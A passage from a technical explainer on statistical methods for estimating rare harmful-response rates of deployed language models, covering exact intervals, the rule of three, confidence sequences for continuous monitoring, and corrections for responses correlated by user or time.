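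The Wilson interval can also be unreliable at extremely low rates. After a single event, its lower limit is about 0.18 events, compared with 0.025 for Clopper–Pearson. If the expected count is just below 0.18, every sample with an event gives an interval that lies entirely above the true value, and coverage falls to 83.8%. This error is less dangerous than those of the normal interval because it overstates the harm, but one bad response could cause a false alarm.

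### The rule of three

After a sample with no events, a developer usually wants only an upper limit on the rate. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n responses would have a 5% chance of containing no events, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the solution is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A million responses without harm therefore give an upper limit of 0.0003%. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 3.7/n because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on this side. The one-sided limit rises to 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two.

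The rule also gives the sample size needed to find a harm at all. For example, Sheahan and Carroll note that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one event that occurs at a rate of 0.003%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. These limits hold only for the kind of prompts in the test.

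Showing that a new model has halved a rate is harder. Kaur compares the probability of a clean result under the old rate and under half of it. If the old rate was 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely after the improvement as before. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence of improvement. At that rate, a clean run would need about 4,600 prompts to be ten times as likely after the improvement as before.

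An auditor who wants to prove that a model sometimes causes a certain harm must find at least one case of it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of zero for a model that gave no harmful output in the test, and notes that a positive bound needs a very large sample when harm is rare.

Williams and colleagues compare predicted and actual rates by their ratio, which is undefined if one of them is zero. They therefore estimate the rate from K events in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the mean of the Jeffreys distribution. This avoids zeros but makes the ratio depend on the sample sizes. Zero events in 100,000 responses gives an estimate of 0.0005%, and zero events in 700,000 gives 0.00007%. These estimates differ by a factor of seven, although neither sample contains any evidence of a difference.

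### What tests of small evaluations add

Recent work on language-model evaluations reaches similar conclusions about the normal interval, but usually states them in terms of the number of test items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples also fell short, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and found that Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on yes-or-no data.

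Bowyer and colleagues warn that the normal interval is unreliable below a few hundred items, and they deliberately give no exact threshold. For rare harms, even a rough threshold on the number of items is misleading. The normal interval has almost the same coverage with a million responses at a rate of 0.001% as it had in their simulation with 100 items. The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but neither 15 items nor 1,500 are enough if the expected number of harmful ones is below one.

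The simulations also provide little evidence about which repair is best for rare harms. A true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.1% only once in a thousand draws, so such rates barely affect the average coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' main experiment. The exact calculations in the table above are better evidence for choosing a repair for rare harms.

### How many responses a stated precision takes

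The standard error of a count is about the square root of the count, so the relative half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96/√(np). A precision of ±10% takes 384 harmful responses whatever the rate, and ±20% takes 96. Dividing these counts by the rate gives the number of responses to label:

| Harm rate | 95% chance of at least one event | ±50% | ±20% | ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
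| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million | 38 million |

The ±50% column is only a rough guide. It corresponds to about 15 events, for which the exact interval extends from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it.

Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 show how much precision can vary within one sample. In about 700,000 conversations, a rate of 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns corresponds to about 2,260 events, which gives a sampling error of ±4%. The extremism rate, 4.6 per 100,000, corresponds to about 32 events, which gives a sampling error of ±35%. Estimating the extremism rate as precisely as the fabrication rate would take roughly 49 million conversations. Labelling suspicious conversations more often than others can yield more events for the same effort, but the estimate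 then has to correct for the selection.

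## Intervals that are read again and again

The stated coverage of the normal interval, the exact intervals for small counts and the bootstrap interval applies at a single sample size, which the developer has to choose before seeing the labels. But a dashboard recomputes the interval every day, and a team may withdraw a model on the first day the whole interval lies above an agreed limit. Statisticians call this optional stopping, because the data determine when the observation ends. Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that repeated prompting of deployed models and selective use of their outputs raise the same issue.

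### How the error accumulates

Suppose the harm rate is constant and the developer reads the 95% interval after each of several equal batches of responses. Every interval has a 5% chance of missing the rate, but the chance that at least one of them misses is higher. The misses are not independent, because each interval reuses all the earlier labels. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, set out the joint distribution: in large samples, the standardized errors at sample sizes n₁ < n₂ are jointly normal with correlation √(n₁/n₂). This determines the chance of at least one miss:

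| Readings | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent 95% intervals would have a 23% chance of missing the true rate at least once, so the overlap helps, but not enough. With 30 daily readings, the chance of at least one miss is about 28%. If the true rate equals the agreed limit, about half of these errors are false alarms, so the team has roughly a 14% chance of wrongly withdrawing the model within a month, compared with 2.5% for a single reading.

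With unlimited readings, a 95% interval is certain to miss the true rate at some point. Let Z_n be the error of p̂ after n responses, divided by its standard error. The law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability 1, the peaks of |Z_n| keep returning to about √(2 ln ln n). This grows without limit, so |Z_n| exceeds 1.96, or any other fixed multiplier, at infinitely many n. But it grows extremely slowly, from 2.3 at a million responses to only 3.2 at 10⁸⁰, the number of atoms in the universe according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). An interval therefore needs only a modestly larger multiplier to cover the true rate at every reading, as long as the multiplier keeps growing with n.

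### A sequence for a binary stream

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … that all contain their targets at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(p is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

A time-uniform guarantee covers the whole series of intervals at once, rather than each n separately as a fixed-time guarantee does. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − δ at any random time, including one that somebody picks afterwards because the interval looked striking.

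For harm labels, one can build such a sequence from a betting game. Take a candidate rate q and start with a wealth of 1. Before response k, forecast the chance of harm from the S_(k−1) harmful responses so far:

f_k = (S_(k−1) + 1)/(k + 1)

If the response is harmful, multiply the wealth by f_k/q. If it is harmless, multiply by (1 − f_k)/(1 − q). When q is the true rate, the expected multiplier is q × f_k/q + (1 − q) × (1 − f_k)/(1 − q) = 1, whatever the forecast. The game is then fair at every step, and a process with this property is a martingale. When q is wrong, the forecasts eventually beat it and the wealth grows. The five labels used earlier give:

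| k | X_k | Forecast | Wealth against q = 2% | Wealth against q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 8.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.34 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.66 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 44.3 | 0.48 |

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that a gambler's wealth in a fair game ever reaches a given level. Suppose a gambler starts with 1, can never go below zero, and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Since the game is fair, the gambler's average wealth is never above 1. If the probability of reaching 20 is π, the average wealth is at least 20π, so π is at most 1/20. In general, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) describes this as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

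The confidence sequence consists of every q against which the wealth is still below 1/δ. The true rate drops out only if the wealth in its own, fair game reaches 1/δ, and Ville's inequality gives this a probability of at most δ over the whole stream. In the example, 2% drops out at the fifth response. Multiplying out the wealth gives a closed form, which *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability* (2017) traces to Ville's work. After n responses with S harmful ones, the interval contains every q with

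(n + 1) × C(n, S) × q^S × (1 − q)^(n−S) > δ

where C(n, S) is the binomial coefficient. After the five labels it runs from 3% to 90%. The developer still needs only two counters.

The left side is also the posterior density of q under a uniform prior. The interval therefore excludes rates whose density has fallen to a twentieth of its prior value, but its coverage holds even if the prior is wrong. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies the same ratio to random draws from a finite population, such as a finished month's log.

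A first forecast of 50% is far too high for a rare harm. After a million responses with 1,000 harmful ones, the interval is 850 to 1,166 events, over two and a half times as wide as the fixed-time interval of 938 to 1,062. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, allow any Beta distribution in place of the uniform one. With a Beta(1, 999) distribution, the first forecast is 0.1% and the interval is narrower, at 890 to 1,119. The developer has to choose this distribution before the stream starts, and a bad choice widens the interval but does not reduce its coverage.

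The sequence doesn't use a normal approximation, so it also works when harmful responses are few or absent. With this choice, the upper limit after a million responses with no harmful ones is 9.9 per million, compared with 3.7 per million for the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

### Severity scores and other bounded data

If the judge gives each response a severity score between 0 and 1, the target is the mean score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas play one game for each candidate mean m. Before each score X_k, the bettor uses past data to pick a stake λ_k small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ_k(X_k − m). At the true mean this factor has expectation 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before. The binary game is the case λ_k = (f_k − q)/(q(1 − q)). The scores may depend on one another, as long as the expected score given the past stays the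 same. In their simulations, these intervals were much narrower than earlier ones for bounded data.

Howard and colleagues give a formula that needs no game. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean of the scores before it, or 1 if that is larger. The 95% sequence for the total score is then the observed total plus or minus

1.7√(V(ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13

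In the running example, V is about 999 after a million responses, and the interval is 1,000 ± 150. After 10,000 responses with ten harmful ones, the interval is 10 ± 29, and its width is mostly due to the constant 13. The binary sequence is therefore far better for plain labels.

Howard and colleagues also tested what happens without such safety margins by simulating 1,000 streams of 100,000 labels with a true rate of 1%. A confidence sequence based on the largest possible variance for data between 0 and 1 was far too wide. Another, which used the estimated variance in a formula for normal data, missed the true rate too often. The binary and variance-adaptive sequences kept their coverage.

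### Asymptotic sequences and their width

Regression coefficients have no such exact game. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, therefore developed a counterpart to the normal interval for continuous reading. For i.i.d. data it is p̂ ± c_n × (standard error), with

c_n = √[(1 + 1/u)(ln(1 + u) + 2 ln(1/δ))], where u = ρ²n

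The developer picks ρ in advance to set where the interval is tightest relative to the standard error. For δ = 0.05, the smallest value of c_n is 3.03, at u = 8.2. The table compares this sequence, tuned for 100,000 responses, with the fixed-time normal interval and the binary sequence with the Beta(1, 999) start. All limits are numbers of harmful responses.

| Responses | Harmful | Fixed-time interval | Binary sequence | Asymptotic sequence |
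|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 to 16 | 3 to 22 | 0 to 22 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 80 to 120 | 71 to 136 | 70 to 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 938 to 1,062 | 890 to 1,119 | 897 to 1,103 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,804 to 10,196 | 9,613 to 10,397 | 9,644 to 10,356 |

Both sequences are roughly one and a half to two times as wide as the fixed-time interval. At a million responses, c_n is 3.25, and matching the fixed-time interval's width would take nearly three times as many labels.

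The multiplier c_n grows like √(ln n), faster than the law of the iterated logarithm requires. Howard and colleagues give a boundary that grows at the slower rate but has larger constants. In the running example, that boundary would give an interval of 1,000 ± 137 at a million responses, and its interval would become the narrower of the two only after about 20 billion responses.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues call a confidence sequence asymptotic if there is an exact one, usually unknown, and the ratio of the two widths tends to 1 with probability 1. To prove this, they use stronger theorems than the ordinary central limit theorem, which describes only one sample size at a time. These theorems approximate the whole path of the running mean by the path of a mean of normal variables.

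For rare harms, this interval collapses to zero until the first harmful response, just as the normal one does, so a sequence read from the first response would almost always miss the true rate immediately. A developer should start reading it only when many harmful responses are expected, say after 100,000 responses, or use the binary sequence instead.

### Averaged stochastic approximation

In *Asymptotic Time-Uniform Inference for Parameters in Averaged Stochastic Approximation*, Xie, Jin and colleagues (2024) extend these sequences to the Polyak–Ruppert average. They assume i.i.d. observations, a step exponent strictly between 1/2 and 1, noise with more than four finite moments (more still for exponents close to 1), and a correction that is nearly linear close to the root. They estimate the covariance with the plug-in method. Logistic regression is one of their examples.

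For a single coefficient, their narrowest boundary is almost the same as the formula for c_n above. In the earlier regression, the night-time increase in the harm rate had a fixed-time interval of 0.111 to 0.139 percentage points after a million responses. With c_n = 3.25, the interval would be about 0.102 to 0.148. For d coefficients at once, the confidence region is an ellipsoid, and d ln(1 + u) replaces ln(1 + u) in the formula.

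Their coverage theorem guarantees that the probability of no miss from response m onwards has a limit of at least 1 − δ as m grows. The limit is in fact 1 for any δ, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the estimate eventually stays inside a boundary that grows like √(ln n). The guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds, since it would hold just as well for the narrower intervals computed with δ = 0.5. Waudby-Smith and colleagues had rejected this form of guarantee as a definition for that reason.

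A different theorem in the paper supports the intervals better. Xie and colleagues prove that the whole path of the averaged estimate approaches that of a mean of i.i.d. normal variables, with an error that becomes negligible compared with the width of the interval. For one coefficient, this is enough to meet the stricter definition, but the theorem doesn't give the number of responses needed for the error to become negligible. With bounded noise and several coefficients, the proven bound on the error, relative to 1/√n, shrinks only like n^(−1/(50d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For five coefficients, this factor is still about 0.95 after a million responses. The true error may shrink much faster, because the slow rate comes from a general theorem used in the proof.

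Simulations are therefore the main evidence for how these intervals perform at practical sample sizes. Xie and colleagues ran linear and logistic regressions with one and five coefficients, each 1,000 times for 150,000 steps, and checked from step 1,000 onwards whether the intervals missed the true value. Fixed-time intervals fell short of the nominal coverage over the whole run, while all three proposed sequences reached it. The narrowest sequence was about twice as wide as the fixed-time interval. But about half the outcomes in the logistic data were positive, so the checks began after some 500 positives, whereas at a harm rate of 0.1% they would begin after about one.

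### When to stop the algorithm

A developer might also want to know when stochastic gradient descent has run long enough. Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, bound the gap between the loss of the averaged estimate and the smallest possible loss. Their upper limit U_n holds simultaneously at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can stop at the first n where U_n falls below a chosen tolerance ε. For convex losses, including those that are not strongly convex, such as logistic loss, the method needs unbiased gradients, light-tailed noise, and a known bounded region that contains the estimates.

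A small loss gap does not guarantee an accurate harm rate. In a logistic model with only an intercept and a true rate of 0.1%, an estimate of 0.2% has an average loss only 0.0003 above the minimum. A developer who sets ε = 0.001 could therefore stop at an estimate that is twice the true rate. These rules help developers decide how much computation to use, but the harm rate still needs its own confidence interval.

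### Scheduled reports and open-ended alarms

A fixed-time interval is the right choice when the developer sets a report's date or sample size in advance and publishes the report regardless of the results. A confidence sequence would be wider than necessary there. The fixed-time interval's 5% error rate applies to each report separately. If twelve monthly reports each use only that month's labels, the chance that at least one interval misses its target is 46%.

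For an alarm, the confidence sequence is worth using even though it is wider than the fixed-time interval. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a new model has a harm rate of 0.2% from its first day. If the observed share matches the true rate, the fixed-time interval excludes 0.1% after about 8,000 responses and the binary sequence after about 13,000. At a million responses a month, both happen on the first day. A rate of 0.11% takes longer to detect, about 13 days with the fixed-time interval and six weeks with the sequence. A team that can't accept that delay should openly raise δ rather than read fixed-time intervals daily, which also raises the error rate, but by an unstated amount.

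The interval can be narrower when the monitoring has a known end. If a team will read it at exactly ten evenly spaced times, Pocock's 1977 method replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.56 at every reading. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method starts at 6.6 and ends at 2.09, so the final interval is only about 6% wider than a fixed-time one, but an early alarm requires an extreme result. Mathis and Waudby-Smith extend both methods to continuous reading within a window. Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 responses, a constant multiplier of about 2.8 is enough, which gives 1,000 ± 90 at the end. In their simulations, continuous reading led to earlier stopping on average, while a few scheduled readings gave a slightly better chance of detecting a difference at all.

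A team can use a confidence sequence for alarms and still publish a fixed-time interval at the end of the month, as long as it publishes on that date even if an alarm has sounded. If an alarm ends the labelling early, only the sequence remains valid. When the rate is constant, the team may also intersect all the intervals in the sequence so far, which keeps the same coverage and can only narrow the result. Howard and colleagues warn that the intersection can become empty, most likely because the rate has drifted.

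## Responses that depend on one another

If a few people caused most of the 1,000 harmful responses in a log, the log contains less information than the formulas so far imply. They assume independent labels, and even the betting sequences need the chance of harm to stay the same whatever happened before. Both assumptions can fail even when the average harm rate stays at 0.1% all month. A larger log does not solve the problem by itself. *Estimating Uncertainty for Massive Data Streams* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2012) reports from experience at Google that massive samples do not remove the need to calculate uncertainty.

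Xie describes deployment as one dependent process. Interaction t consists of a prompt P_t, a response R_t and any feedback U_t from the user, a tool or the environment. The prompt may depend on all earlier interactions, and the response comes from a distribution that depends on the prompt and that history. A score S_t, here the harm label, summarizes the interaction. Xie concludes that statisticians should analyse whole trajectories instead of single prompts and responses.

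Dependence has other sources besides one person retrying a jailbreak. Once a model has given part of a harmful answer, that part is in its context at the next turn and can influence its next response. If someone posts a working jailbreak, hundreds of others may copy it. A safety filter that fails for ten minutes affects everyone online during that time. These events can all occur at a steady average frequency, so the overall rate need not change.

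### Twenty responses to each user

Suppose the million responses went to 50,000 users, 20 to each, and the labels of any two responses to the same user have a correlation of 0.2. At a harm rate of 0.1%, if one response to a user is harmful, each of the others has about a 20% chance of being harmful. This would happen if, for example, one user in 200 made requests that drew a harmful response one time in five, and no other user received any. About 250 users would then account for all 1,000 harmful responses.

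The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Each response here has 19 others from the same user, so the variance of p̂ is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.8 × p(1 − p)/n

With m responses per user and a within-user correlation of r, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be if the responses were independent. When this factor is 4.8, the standard error is √4.8 ≈ 2.2 times as large, and the correct 95% interval is 1,000 ± 136 harmful responses instead of 1,000 ± 62. The usual interval extends only 0.89 true standard errors to each side, so it contains the target about 63% of the time.

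| Within-user correlation | Variance factor | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 ± 62 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 1,000 ± 68 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,000 ± 87 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1,000 ± 136 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1,000 ± 201 | 45% |

Uneven use increases the variance further. If 2,500 heavy users received 200 responses each and the other 47,500 users shared the remaining half million, the average response would come from a user who received about 104 other responses. With the same correlation, the variance factor would be about 22.

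Labelling more responses from the same users also adds little information. At a correlation of 0.2, the million labels are equivalent to about 208,000 independent ones, and further labels from these 50,000 users could never raise that above 250,000. If the developer labelled a random 5% of the responses, about one per user, the variance factor would be only 1.19 and the 50,000 labels would be equivalent to about 42,000 independent ones, so labelling all million responses gives about five times as much information for 20 times as many labels.

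The developer needs the wider interval to estimate a harm rate that extends to other users or other months, or to compare two models that served different users. The ordinary formula is correct for the harm rate in a much larger log from which the developer drew the labelled responses at random, because the random draws are independent regardless of how the responses were produced.

### What independent weights leave out

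For a stationary stream read in order of time, the long-run variance takes the place of p(1 − p). It is the variance of one label plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later labels:

r(0) + 2[r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + …]

where r(t) is the covariance between two labels t places apart. The multiplier bootstrap with a fresh weight for every response estimates only r(0).

Liu, Chen and Shang (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Stochastic Gradient Methods under φ-mixing Data*, prove this for the running-mean recursion, with data in which only neighbouring observations are correlated. The scaled error of the averaged estimate then has variance r(0) + 2r(1) in the limit, but the scaled deviation of a replicate has variance r(0). The reason is visible in the two sums:

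- The real error is approximately the sum of X_k − p, divided by n. Its square contains products (X_j − p)(X_k − p), whose averages are the covariances.
- A replicate's deviation is approximately the sum of (w_k − 1)(X_k − p̂), divided by n. Its square contains the same kind of product, multiplied by (w_j − 1)(w_k − 1). The weights are independent and have mean 1, so this factor averages to zero and the covariances disappear.

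Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each response was the average of two neighbouring independent normal values, which makes the long-run variance twice r(0). The bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals covered the mean about 85% of the time, compared with the 83% predicted by the formula.

This result contradicts a theorem that Ramprasad, Li and colleagues (2021) stated in *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. They applied the bootstrap with independent weights to Markov data, where the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state, and claimed that the bootstrap distribution approaches the real one. Samsonov, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical inference for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, call this use of the bootstrap inconsistent and cite the proposition by Liu and colleagues as proof.

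The proposition does not settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues note that their observations need not be Markovian and so fall outside the earlier theorem's conditions. But it is easy to build a Markov example from repeated tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, where each observation is the mean of the last two tosses. Those two tosses form a four-state Markov chain whose state is independent of its past after two steps, and the chain meets all the stated conditions. Each observation has variance 1/8 and neighbours have covariance 1/16, so the long-run variance is 1/4, twice what the bootstrap estimates, and the theorem is therefore too broad.

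In Ramprasad and colleagues' experiments on FrozenLake, a small grid game, the problem did not appear: their intervals for the value of the starting position reached 95% coverage within about 1,000 episodes. They used temporal-difference learning, which may explain the result. If the features can represent the value function exactly, the noise at the solution has mean zero whatever happened before, so the noise at different steps is uncorrelated and independent weights are enough. The same would hold in the earlier example with ordinary and escalated turns, provided that the next turn depends only on the current turn's type. It does not hold for a plain harm rate when users retry jailbreaks.

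### One weight per conversation or user

The simplest fix is to treat each group of dependent responses as one observation. If the groups are conversations, the developer sums A_k and b_k over all turns and makes one correction when the conversation ends. For a plain rate, these sums are the number of responses and the number of harmful ones, so the root is still the harm rate per response. If conversations are independent and have a maximum length, the i.i.d. theorems apply again, with n as the number of conversations.

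A user's conversations may be weeks apart, so waiting for the last one is impractical. Instead, each replicate can use the same weight for all responses to one user. The developer doesn't need to store these weights, because a pseudorandom function can compute them from the account identifier and the replicate's number. For the plain rate, a replicate's deviation is then approximately

(1/n) × the sum over users of (w_u − 1)(Y_u − p̂N_u)

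where user u received N_u responses, Y_u of them harmful. Squaring Y_u − p̂N_u brings in every pair of responses to that user, so the covariances are back. In the example, the squares add up to about 4,800, and the square root gives the correct standard error of 69 events. The theorems for the recursive bootstrap do not cover repeated weights, but this calculation supports them when no single user supplies much of the stream.

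For a plain rate, the developer can compute the same sum of squares directly from two counters per user. This gives the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. The paper describes it as a "sliding scale" between treating every question as independent and treating each group as a single observation.

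Another common method is to average within groups and analyse the averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether language models refer people to professional support, used many similar prompts for each of 42 symptoms and treated the 42 averages as its observations. It describes this as a conservative choice that assumes perfect correlation within a symptom. The choice would not be conservative if the symptoms were a sample from a larger set, because the spread of the averages already reflects the actual correlation. With groups of equal size, averaging gives essentially the clustered standard error. In the example with 50,000 users, it gives the right variance factor of 4.8, not the factor of 20 that perfect correlation would imply.

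Clustered standard errors need many groups. Bowyer and colleagues show that they fail in small evaluations, and compare them with a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate, which varies around the overall rate. For rare harms, the accuracy of clustered standard errors depends on how many users had a harmful response. With 250 such users, the total number of harmful responses is about as skewed as a count of 160 independent events, so a normal interval is still adequate. But if all ten harmful responses in a million came from one person, the exact interval of 4.8 to 18.4 events would be far too narrow.

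When responses to the same user depend on one another, the rule of three has to count users instead of responses. If 50,000 users receive a million responses and none is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the share of users who receive harmful responses is 3/50,000, or 0.006%. Without an assumption about how often affected users receive them, the limit on the rate per response is also 0.006%, which is 20 times the limit for independent responses.

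### Blocks of time

Giving each user a single bootstrap weight does not capture dependence between users. Suppose a safety filter fails at random about ten times a month, for ten minutes each time, and each failure lets through an average of 20 harmful responses to 20 different people. Another 800 harmful responses a month are independent. The failures contribute 10 × (20² + 20) = 4,200 to the variance of the monthly count, which makes the total 5,000, compared with 1,000 if all the harmful responses were independent. Clustering by user would capture almost none of this increase.

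Here the developer can group responses by time. The block bootstrap that Samsonov and colleagues analyse does so with the successive estimates from the recursion:

1. Fix the number of responses n, the block length b = n^(4/5) and the step sizes α_k = c₀(k + k₀)^(−3/5). Run the recursion as usual, without weights.
2. Average every run of b consecutive estimates. These blocks overlap, so there are n − b + 1 of them.
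3. Subtract the overall average θ̄_n from each block average, and multiply each difference by an independent standard normal weight.
4. Add the products and multiply the sum by √b/√(n − b + 1). The distribution of the result over the random weights approximates that of √n(θ̄_n − θ*).

A block average contains the combined effect of all the responses in the block, including their covariances. Only the covariances between responses on either side of a block's edge are lost, and these matter less as the blocks get longer. Since the weights are normal, the result in step 4 is normal as well, and the developer can calculate its variance without drawing any weights:

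σ̂² = b/(n − b + 1) × the sum of (block average − θ̄_n)²

The interval is θ̄_n ± 1.96σ̂/√n. A developer can compute it from running totals and the last b estimates, without keeping any conversations.

At a million responses, the block length b is 63,096, so the stream is only about 16 blocks long. Even in good conditions, the estimated standard error is then uncertain by roughly 15%. As with batch means, the blocks must be longer than the time it takes for the correlation between successive estimates to fade, which is on the order of n^γ responses.

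Liu and colleagues propose dividing the stream into shorter blocks that gradually grow in length. Their method runs two recursions, one on the odd-numbered blocks and one on the even-numbered ones. Each recursion makes one correction per block, based on the average of that block's responses. Because each recursion skips every other block, its successive corrections are nearly independent. In a replicate, each pair of neighbouring blocks shares one weight. With the recommended settings, coverage in their simulations was close to 95%, but they prove only that the method is correct in the limit. After a million responses, the blocks would be only about 28 responses long. At a million responses a month, that is little more than a minute of traffic, too short to contain a ten-minute failure.

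For a plain rate, the developer can compare daily counts instead of using the recursion. A ten-minute failure almost always falls within one day, and whole days average out the regular difference between day and night. With 30 daily counts, the interval uses the t value of 2.05 instead of 1.96. If dependence within users matters too, the developer can add the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by day, then subtract the variance clustered by user and day together, which the sum counts twice.

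### How slowly the guarantees improve

Samsonov and colleagues gave the first finite-sample bounds for a bootstrap of stochastic approximation with Markov data. The bounds apply to one coefficient or one linear combination of coefficients. The table compares them with Butyrin and colleagues' 2026 result for i.i.d. data, omitting logarithmic factors and setting every constant to 1.

| Error | Rate | Size at a million responses | Data needed to halve it |
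|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, i.i.d. data | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| Normal approximation, Markov data | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 | 16 times |
| Variance estimate, Markov data | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 | 256 times |
| Coverage, Markov data | n^(−1/10) | 0.25 | 1,024 times |

The three Markov rates need different settings. The normal approximation is best at a step exponent γ of 3/4, and the variance estimate is best at γ just above 1/2 with blocks of length b = n^(3/4). For coverage, Samsonov and colleagues balance an error of n^(1/2−γ) from the normal approximation, one of n^(γ/2)/√b from blocks that are too short, and one of √(b/n) from having too few blocks. All three errors are n^(−1/10) when γ = 3/5 and b = n^(4/5).

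More recently, Cai, Qin and Zhang (2026) improved the first of the three in *Berry–Esseen bounds for stochastic approximation with Markovian noise*. For problems with a single unknown, they obtain an error of order n^(−γ/2) after correcting a bias, and of order n^(1/2−γ) without that correction. The bias arises when how strongly each step corrects the estimate varies and depends on earlier noise. This could happen when estimating the harm rate on requests that are not benign, if people who get a harmful answer ask for more and those who are refused give up. A harmful response then raises the estimate just before a run of requests that pull it back down, so the average ends up slightly too low.

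For the plain harm rate, every correction has the same strength, so this bias does not arise. With γ = 3/4 and n = 1,000,000 responses, n^(−γ/2) is about 0.006. The shape of the distribution is therefore probably a smaller problem than its variance, which Cai and colleagues do not estimate.

According to *Online Covariance Estimation in Nonsmooth Stochastic Approximation* (2025), the usual online variance estimator, computed from batches of estimates, converges slowly even for i.i.d. data, at the rate n^(−1/8). *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction* (2026) offers a version with less bias and faster convergence. For a plain rate, using daily counts avoids the part of the slowdown that comes from the recursion.

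### What the assumptions mean for traffic

The bounds by Samsonov and colleagues require the effect of the starting state to fade quickly. For any two starting states, the probabilities of any given event must differ by at most 1/4 after a certain number of responses, called the mixing time, by at most 1/16 after twice that number, and so on. The state has to include everything that helps predict later labels, such as open conversations, active users and jailbreaks in circulation.

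Unlike brief filter failures, persistent users do not fit this description. If the 250 people in the example return at random times throughout the month, their responses remain correlated across the whole log. Each block of 63,096 responses then contains much the same mix of users, and an unusually large number of such people raises the harm rate in every block. Comparing blocks cannot reveal this shared error, so the block bootstrap would give nearly the same interval as the ordinary formula, with about 63% coverage. The developer therefore has to group by user.

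The mixing time is counted in responses, so it grows with traffic. A ten-minute failure spans about 230 responses at a million responses a month, but about 690,000 at 100 million a day. The busier service collects more labels but does not have more independent failures per month. The bounds also grow with the square or cube of the mixing time. For the plain rate with c₀ = 1/2 and a mixing time of 100 responses, the explicit conditions require the step-size offset k₀ to exceed seven million, which is more than the total number of responses in the example.

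Finally, the developer must know the number of labelled responses, n, in advance, because the block length and the smallest permitted offset depend on it. A report on "the first million labelled responses" meets this condition, but a report on "all responses in June" meets it only if the developer fixes the number of labels beforehand and spreads them over the month.

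## Rates that change during deployment

The normal interval, the bootstrap and the block methods all assume that every label comes from the same distribution. Few deployments meet this condition for long. Whether the usual interval remains valid when the distribution changes depends on which rate it is meant to cover.

### How much production rates move

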